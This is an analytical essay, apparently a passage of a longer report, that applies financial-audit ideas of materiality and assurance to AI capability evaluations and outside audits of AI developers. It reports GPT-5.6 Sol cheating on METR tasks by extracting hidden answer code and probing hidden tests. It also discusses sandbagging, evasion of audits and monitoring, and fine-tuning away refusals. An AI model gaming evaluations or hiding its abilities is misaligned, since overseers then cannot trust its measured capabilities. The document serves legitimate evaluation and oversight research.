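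In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, discuss a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%. Its management and auditor call this immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff accept a percentage as a first step, but say that relying on it exclusively has no basis in law or the accounting literature. They ask whether a reasonable person would probably consider the matter important.

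A small error can therefore be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, or conceals a breach of a regulation or loan agreement. Suppose the bank has promised one of its own lenders that it will earn at least $9.7 million a year. Ignoring tax, the correction reduces its profit to $9.6 million. The bank has broken its promise, so the $0.4 million error is very likely material even though it is below 5%.

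SAB 99 is staff guidance, not a formal Commission rule, but it has lasted. Around SAB 99's 25th anniversary, Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts saw no need to change it, although some thought accountants might need better training in applying it.

The auditor's range in this example is $1.0 million wide, twice the 5% line. The guidance in ISA 540 allows this, and notes that ranges several times larger than materiality are more common in banking and insurance. When the range is that wide, the auditor has to pay more attention to whether the company has told readers how uncertain the figure is.

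### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted capability estimates. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

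METR estimates it in three steps. It first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six runs at each task. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. With task length on a logarithmic scale, one way to write the curve is

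p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The curve can be quite shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 70 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6. At that slope, a rise of ten percentage points in the model's success rate on tasks near the 50% crossing would roughly double its 12-hour horizon to 24 hours. Scoring a modest number of long runs differently can therefore change the estimate a lot.

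METR also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task does not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

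METR could count these runs in three ways. If the aim is to measure how well the model does the tasks within the rules, each way implies a different guess about what would have happened without cheating.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied guess about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed |
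| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well as in its other runs of similar length |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model would have succeeded |

An invented example shows how the three can differ so much. Suppose the model makes 60 attempts at long tasks. It solves 12 honestly, fails 18 honestly and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure (12 of 60), 40% if the evaluator discards those runs (12 of 30), and 70% if cheating counts as success (42 of 60). On a shallow curve, those rates would imply very different horizons.

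Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The narrower interval of 5 to 40 hours, which comes from counting cheating as failure, doesn't include the uncertainty about whether that was the right decision.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

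### What an auditor could conclude about the horizon

METR made this measurement itself rather than auditing someone else's, but a second assessor could audit METR's 11.3 hours in the same way as the bank's $2.0 million.

In reviewing the method, the assessor would find that METR treated cheating as it had for earlier models, and this consistency counts in the method's favor. Whether the treatment is suitable depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried that AI will automate research would probably accept counting cheating runs as failures, because a model that copies the answer has not done the research. But this could understate the model's hacking ability, and a reader worried about hacking might object to it, because finding a hole in the test environment and extracting hidden code is close to the dangerous skill.

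The assessor would then ask how much of the spread is true estimation uncertainty. Some of it is probably avoidable. METR could close the loopholes the model exploited, state the rules more clearly and run those tasks again. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An ISA 540 auditor would ask management for this kind of extra work before accepting a wide range. The reruns would take time, since METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and the model might find new loopholes.

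Rerunning the evaluation would not add more long tasks to the suite, a problem METR has since worked on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November, and the title also describes these capabilities as harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Scoring the open-ended tasks takes more human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. An auditor would want to know whether a second group of scorers would agree.

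For the June measurement, an auditor who wanted to give a range would have to support both ends. The low end of about 5 hours has reasonable support because it comes from the strictest treatment of cheating. Any cheating METR missed, however, would make even that figure too high. The evidence doesn't support any upper end. The 270-hour figure depends on counting forbidden shortcuts as successes and is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. So the auditor could conclude that the horizon is probably at least 5 hours, but could not give a clean opinion that it is about 11.

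The auditor could still approve of how METR described the uncertainty. Under ISA 540, the auditor checks whether a company presents an estimate as an estimate and explains its limits, including how much the result could vary. METR did this by publishing all three figures, explaining why they differed and declining to endorse any of them. A company that published only "11.3 hours" would deserve a much worse audit opinion, even if its calculation were the same.

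METR also judged, without relying on the horizon, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is legitimate, since auditors also use comparable cases when they cannot measure something directly. But the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and an auditor would have to check that they were accurate and complete. The trend is weaker evidence, because an outside test is supposed to catch a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

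### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, gives a model unfamiliar puzzle-like games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

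With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, so an auditor already has a sensitivity analysis.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
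|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels because each is the best its harness achieved. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to about 81 percentage points. Effort made almost no difference to scores within the Provider Adapter. The higher headline score cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

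ARC Prize explains that these scores measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Treating the scores as two ends of a range and settling on 81% in the middle would therefore be a mistake. An ISA 540 auditor could accept both as reasonable, as long as each is clearly labeled. ARC Prize now plans to publish both, with labels.

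The auditor would object to comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

An auditor would also look for bias. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% as the score that "saturates" the benchmark. Choosing the more flattering of two defensible figures is one of the warning signs in ISA 540. But OpenAI had a reason for preferring this method and had published it weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations raised Sol's low scores. If customers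 use the model with those settings on, testing it that way makes sense.

The requirement that assumptions agree across a business can also apply to AI evaluations. A developer wants a high score on a puzzle benchmark but may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If the developer knows that two settings can triple a score, an auditor should ask whether those settings were also on during the safety tests. For a dangerous ability, the higher result would take precedence, because a score shows only the minimum the model can do.

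### Materiality based on a decision

The 5% rule does not carry over well to capability scores. Five percent of 11.3 hours is 34 minutes, but a regulator cannot tell from that figure whether the error matters. Developers and regulators use these scores largely to decide on safeguards, so it would be more useful to extend the reasoning from the earlier 6% example and call an error material if correcting it could move the model across a safety threshold.

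For a score s below a threshold T, an error that understates the score by d is material if

s + d ≥ T

If the evidence supports only a range from L to U, the uncertainty is material when L is below the threshold and U is at or above it, because the auditor then cannot tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

The thresholds of 4, 30 and 2,000 hours are invented for illustration; OpenAI's own threshold is not a number of hours. The first row uses an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

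| Measurement | Threshold of 4 hours | Threshold of 30 hours | Threshold of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 1.25 to 5.8 hours | Cannot tell | Below | Below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure, 5 to 40 hours | Above | Cannot tell | Below |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded, 13 to 11,400 hours | Above | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The top of the range for Codex-Max is almost five times the bottom, but this makes no difference if the threshold is 30 hours. METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on earlier ones despite the wide range. The dispute over how to count Sol's cheating also makes no difference if the threshold is 4 hours, because both intervals are above it and the developer would need the stricter safeguards either way.

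With a threshold of 30 hours, the dispute is clearly material, because the threshold falls between the two estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours and neither interval settles whether it has been crossed. A threshold of 2,000 hours looks far from 11.3, but the auditor could dismiss the uncertainty only after justifying the decision to count cheating as failure. The same rule works for Astra. If a hypothetical policy required action at 50% on ARC-AGI-3, the best score from either harness would trigger it, but at 80% the result would depend on which harness was used.

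In practice, too, an estimate can be close to a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR estimate that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a policy required action when the pace doubled, an auditor could not tell from this estimate whether the threshold had been reached.

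This rule would help an assessor plan the work as well as judge the result. With a score of 6% and a threshold of 20%, the assessor needs procedures that could find an understatement of 14 percentage points. If the score were 18%, the assessor would need to try much harder to raise it before accepting it. The assessor should also add errors together, as the SEC staff advise for accounts. A scoring mistake worth 8 points or a faulty tool worth 7 would leave the 6% model below the threshold, but both together would take it to 21%.

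The rule treats imprecision differently from financial practice. SAB 99 cites an accounting principle that people may consider larger errors immaterial when less precision is attainable. This is sensible for investors, who can demand a lower price for shares in a company with uncertain accounts. But a safety threshold doesn't move because the test is imprecise, and if developers could tolerate larger errors on worse tests, they would have a reason to keep the tests bad. When the range includes the threshold, it would be safer to apply the stricter safeguards until someone narrows the range, although some of those models would turn out to be harmless.

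Decision-based materiality can also be too narrow. The SEC staff's list includes errors that hide a change in trend, and trends matter for AI even when every model is below the threshold. According to Newsroom America, METR's original data showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals more than ten months of progress. A regulator deciding when to prepare for the next threshold would care about that difference even if neither figure required action today. An error can therefore be material without moving a result across a threshold, so the threshold test should be a minimum.

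### Past outcomes and agreed methods

The bank's auditor eventually finds out how many borrowers defaulted, but METR has less to check its estimates against. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Under ISA 540, auditors can review such re-estimates when they have no outcome to look at. These revisions are useful because they show how much the results depend on the tasks, but they only compare one METR measurement with another.

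Records of real work come closer to an outcome. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported OpenAI's own figures for its internal research. AI agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours. By comparison, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon and the slope implied by the Opus figures should complete about 69% of 3-hour tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

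The comparison suggests that the horizon is a poor forecast of performance inside a company. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the two sets of tasks differ. A bank would have a similar problem if it checked its forecast of mortgage defaults against credit card defaults. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that they are cleaner than most real work. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI says the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

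For the most dangerous abilities, there may never be an outcome to check. If nobody uses a model for a major cyberattack, the model may have been incapable of it, or nobody may have tried. According to the guidance in ISA 540, some accounting estimates have no observable outcome either. But a bank can often predict losses across thousands of loans better than for any one borrower, whereas a developer usually has to make its decision about one new model.

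Financial auditors can assess an estimate when the outcome is unknown partly because accounting standards define what the estimate should measure. For fair value, the company must use the assumptions that buyers and sellers in the market would use, even if management has other plans for the asset. The auditor and management may still disagree about the number. Evaluators have not agreed on whether a horizon should count successes achieved by cheating, or which harness a test of dangerous abilities should use. Until they do, an assessor can check the calculation, rerun the test under other assumptions and insist on publishing the full range, but has no standard for rejecting a developer's choice of 11.3 hours over 71.

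## Four assurance levels proposed for frontier AI companies

Evaluators do not yet agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, but an assessor can still tell readers how much checking supports a conclusion. Accountants do this with two levels, limited and reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of frontier AI developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best.

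Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It is a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a kind of think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an audit firm. The proposal has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. They include staff of organisations that test models, certify products and insure AI risks, all of which could gain work if audits became common.

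### What each level involves

In this proposal, auditors use information that the company does not publish to check its claims about safety and security and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The assurance level indicates how thorough the auditors were and how much they took on trust. In the table, *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
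|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Partial view of the internals; all safeguards removable; samples of training and test logs | Everything, including weights and training data | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure |
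| Access to the company | Organisation chart, signed statements, key staff | Internal safety documents, decision records, staff from several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Several independently chosen audit teams; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited adversarial testing | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; extensive adversarial testing; looking for sandbagging | Automated monitoring of training and deployment; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; attacks on the monitoring itself; rewards for whistleblowers |
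| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
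| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Available now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates, and their 2027 dates are based on the assumption that large investments begin soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits.

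The level 1 budget looks small for capability testing. ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, so $300,000 would cover eleven such runs if none of it went to staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power for their work but do not specify an amount. They report that outside evaluators currently rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, often get only days, and have a fraction of the developer's computing budget.

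### Where the levels fall on the accountants' scale

Level 1 resembles limited assurance. In Brundage and colleagues' example, auditors spend three weeks with a system and report that they found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Accountants giving limited assurance use the same negative wording. Level 1 auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, and Brundage and colleagues concede that this work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

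A level 1 auditor examining the hypothetical developer's score of 6% on network intrusion would use private tests and standard methods, and would probably notice if the developer's harness were worse than usual. But if standard methods also produce a score of about 6% when a better method would reach 25%, the auditor will report no evidence of a problem. Readers of a low score most need to rule out this error, because people who misuse a released model have more than three weeks to find a better method.

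Level 2 is harder to match to a level in ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, which has no level called moderate. Limited assurance under ISAE 3000 covers a range that ends just below reasonable assurance, so an accountant might put level 2 near the top of that range. Brundage and colleagues instead equate level 2 with reasonable assurance in their glossary.

Level 2 auditors spend months on the work and draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Under ISA 200, financial auditors seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement from fraud or error, so they cannot assume there is no fraud. In principle, level 2 therefore provides less than reasonable assurance. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Brundage and colleagues point out that financial audits have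 a weak record of detecting fraud.

Level 2 auditors also assume that the areas they sample represent the rest. They rerun some of the company's own evaluations to check that staff carried them out as described. If the company has run 40 evaluations and misreported three, an auditor who reruns eight at random has about a 50% chance of missing all three. The auditor would use the time better by rerunning the evaluations with scores closest to a safety threshold, although rerunning an evaluation on the same harness does not correct under-elicitation.

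The search for sandbagging could correct an understated score. Suppose the developer deliberately stopped every run after thirty steps to keep the score down. An auditor who assumes good faith would call the limit a mistake, but if removing it raises the score to 25%, the auditor has found the understatement whatever the developer's motive. The assumption of good faith therefore weakens independent elicitation less than it weakens a review of documents. The auditor still needs to know that the developer handed over the right model, and at level 2 would check by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models.

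### Whether more access gives more confidence

Evaluators often describe access to a model in three steps. With *black-box* access, an outsider sends inputs and reads the outputs. *Gray-box* access also shows part of how the model produced them, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights. The first three assurance levels roughly follow these steps.

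More access lets an auditor try more methods, each of which could raise the lower bound on the model's ability, but the methods the auditor actually tries also depend on time, skill and computing power. An outsider who gets the weights for a week might only rerun the developer's harness and report 6%. Another who can only send queries, but spends three months building new harnesses, might reach 15% and so learn more about what the model can do.

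Brundage and colleagues use a separate "outside-the-box" category for models that do not refuse requests and for permission to train a model further. An auditor could therefore see some of a model's internals but still be unable to train it.

The proposal lists abilities that need sophisticated elicitation as a blind spot only at level 1, but auditors at the higher levels could also miss them because no level defines how much elicitation is enough. Brundage and colleagues ask for elicitation "sufficient to surface a model's true capabilities" but give no way to tell when an auditor has achieved this. They also acknowledge that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

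The example conclusions for the four levels show what the extra work provides. The level 1 example concerns what a system can do. At level 2, the auditors reproduce the company's evaluations and confirm that it followed its release procedure. At level 3, they confirm that it carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and at level 4 that it kept to agreed restrictions on further training for dangerous capabilities. These findings about the company's conduct are valuable, but a level 4 auditor could be almost certain that the company had hidden nothing and still not know whether a better harness would raise the score from 6% to 25%.

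Level 3 auditors would also study the models' internals in depth. If researchers develop a reliable way to identify abilities from those internals, white-box access would give much more confidence about a model's limits than it does now.

### Judging a company from one component

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They use the term *abstraction error* for treating a partial or simplified object of study as if it were enough to assess the company's overall risk, and they describe four ways to make this error.

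- **Portfolio blindness.** Auditors test the public model while staff inside the company use a more capable research model.
- **Configuration drift.** The developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, so the tested system is no longer the one in use.
- **Safe parts, unsafe assembly.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help to cause harm when software links many of its actions into a long automated task.
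- **Mismatched security.** The company protects its public product well but its stored weights badly. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

All four could undermine the 6% claim. Theft, for example, would let attackers train the model further, which might raise its score.

To address configuration drift, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and that certificates lapse or drop a level when those conditions change. There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. One option, based on the decision-based test of materiality, is to retest whenever a change could plausibly move the score across a safety threshold. A change like the one between ARC Prize's two harnesses would often require a retest.

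An auditor who examines the whole company and finds good governance, conscientious staff and secure computers may assume that the capability tests were good too, but an orderly process can still fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. Reviewing board minutes and data centres also leaves less time for trying to raise the model's score.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

A company that wants a lighter outside check could start with one on whether it keeps its own promises. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a *safety framework*, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues, including Brundage, describe how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. They distinguish this *compliance review* from an *adequacy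 review*, which asks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. They prefer "review" to "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance.

They suggest three designs. The *Big Four* are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
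| Evidence | High-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents, internal reports and staff interviews | Also walkthroughs, system logs and tests of the models |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company does not comply | No delay to its plans | Delays to certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays to certain actions until it complies in key areas |
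| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues combine different kinds of firms because they rate the Big Four accounting firms low on AI expertise but high on experience with compliance reviews, and give AI evaluation firms such as METR the opposite ratings.

In the minimalist design, nobody outside the company tests a model. For the 6% claim, the reviewer might learn who is responsible for the evaluation and whether the board discussed it, but not whether the tools worked. A level 1 audit gives more direct evidence because the auditors test the system themselves.

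In the comprehensive design, the company first turns its promises into controls, and the reviewer tests a random sample of the controls for each objective. One hypothetical objective is to keep a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after the model's release. The controls for this objective include assigning two named people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every three months.

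A developer could treat elicitation the same way, for example by requiring engineers to spend four weeks trying to raise the score. As with the $50 minimum, a reviewer can easily check that they did, but judging whether four weeks is enough requires an adequacy review. A developer that kept a weak promise would therefore pass the compliance review.

Homewood and colleagues recognise that vague promises are a problem, noting that OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". They recommend "if-then" commitments. A useful one for capability tests might be that if an outside team beats the reported score by five percentage points, the developer repeats the test with that team's methods. The reviewer could check compliance without deciding in advance how much elicitation is enough.

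Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. Those who know that a test was weak may therefore keep quiet, but private interviews might persuade some of them to speak.

### Lessons from accounting and the expectation gap

Brundage and colleagues see financial auditing as perhaps the richest source of models and warnings for AI auditing. It shows that independent professionals can examine highly sensitive records, and that checks on specific claims work well alongside an assessment of internal controls. They compare a *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a new model, to a set of financial statements. They also want AI auditors to distinguish error from fraud and rely on professional judgment, as accountants do.

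The adversarial testing in the proposal comes from *penetration testing* rather than financial auditing. In penetration testing, experts attack a client's computer systems with its permission. If they get in easily, the defences are weak, but if they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. A low capability score has the same limitation, because an evaluator with more resources might get a higher one. Penetration testing may therefore be a closer model than accounting for trying to beat the developer's score.

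The proposal is stricter than financial auditing about refused access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, and they cite auditing standards as precedent. In a financial audit, a scope limitation can prevent the company from getting a clean opinion, but the auditor does not conclude that the accounts are wrong. The stricter rule makes sense for dangerous capabilities because, without it, a developer that withheld a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests would lose only the auditor's approval, and might prefer that to a higher dangerous-capability score.

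They warn of problems seen in finance, including auditors' dependence on a few large clients, standards that lag behind innovation, and box-ticking that misses wider failings. Another is the *expectation gap*, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors agree to do. Many people believe a clean audit means there was no fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

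The gap could be wider for AI. A customer who reads that a developer passed a level 2 audit may believe its model is safe, even though the auditors may have confirmed only that the developer's tests were repeatable and that it followed its release procedure. Under the minimalist compliance review, the public would learn only that a review took place.

To narrow the gap, Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level and reasoning, although the public might see only a summary. They also point to AEF-1, an early standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI and other organisations founded in December 2025. The standard covers disclosure of the evaluators' identity, limits on their access and conflicts of interest.

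Giving each claim its own level would also help. The same audit might provide level 3 assurance for the claim that the company hid no large training runs, but only level 1 for the claim that its model cannot break into a network.

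## Outside reviews of OpenAI's gpt-oss testing and Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders examine parts of their safety testing. These reviews were not audits in the accounting sense, but METR published detailed descriptions of what it saw, asked for and had to accept. Readers can use them to work out what opinion an accountant could have given on the same evidence.

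### Worst-case training of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as a pair of *open-weight* models, meaning anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and train the models further. Developers of other open-weight models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because attackers can train the refusals away. The team carried out such an attack on the larger gpt-oss model.

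OpenAI's researchers call the method *malicious fine-tuning*. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and to find errors that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden code. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

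OpenAI wanted to know how close this training would bring the model to "High", a threshold in its safety policy. A model rated High in biology can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. The trained model improved only slightly at hacking and could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

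An ordinary test would have been misleading. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, but after training it beat the expert score of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They list several reasons why an attacker might do better: their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple, and an attacker could add back the kind of biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

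### What OpenAI showed the reviewers

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method, but not to repeat the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments. This reason is plausible, but the decision meant that only OpenAI ran the most important test.

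According to METR (2025), OpenAI shared a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and test transcripts. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model, so METR was reviewing a method that OpenAI had not finished applying to gpt-oss. This helped because OpenAI could still change the experiment. But METR's follow-up relied on the published paper and OpenAI's replies, and METR does not list any gpt-oss transcripts among the evidence it saw.

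OpenAI also limited the reviewers to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. A financial auditor could not accept the time limit, because under ISA 200 a shortage of time does not justify omitting a necessary procedure. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

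METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None recommended |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

OpenAI added training data on faulty biology protocols, reported refusals separately from other failures, and showed how some scores changed with more attempts. It counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's figures add up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as partly addressed.

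Across all three reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. It published its reasons for declining the other three:

- **Better scaffolding in every test.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to generate several candidate answers or actions each time and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA.** This test asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI agreed that it covered the real risk imperfectly but said that no other test gave the same information.
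- **Comparing refusals in open and closed models.** OpenAI said that closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

The first refusal matters most when a model scores low. OpenAI's hacking experiments partly support it, but they do not show that the gain would also be small in biology.

### A threshold that the reviewers could not see

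METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. An error in this test could therefore decide whether OpenAI rated a model High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated performance and reran the models. It also added a similar test using 52 protocols not available online. No model reached the expert baseline on either test.

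METR still could not find out what score would count as High. OpenAI said it had set in advance internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had recorded them.

The choice of threshold could change the conclusion. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A reader who does not know which threshold OpenAI uses cannot tell whether gpt-oss passed or failed. METR's original discussion of these criteria mentioned differences between OpenAI's draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because its drafts are confidential, and METR did so.

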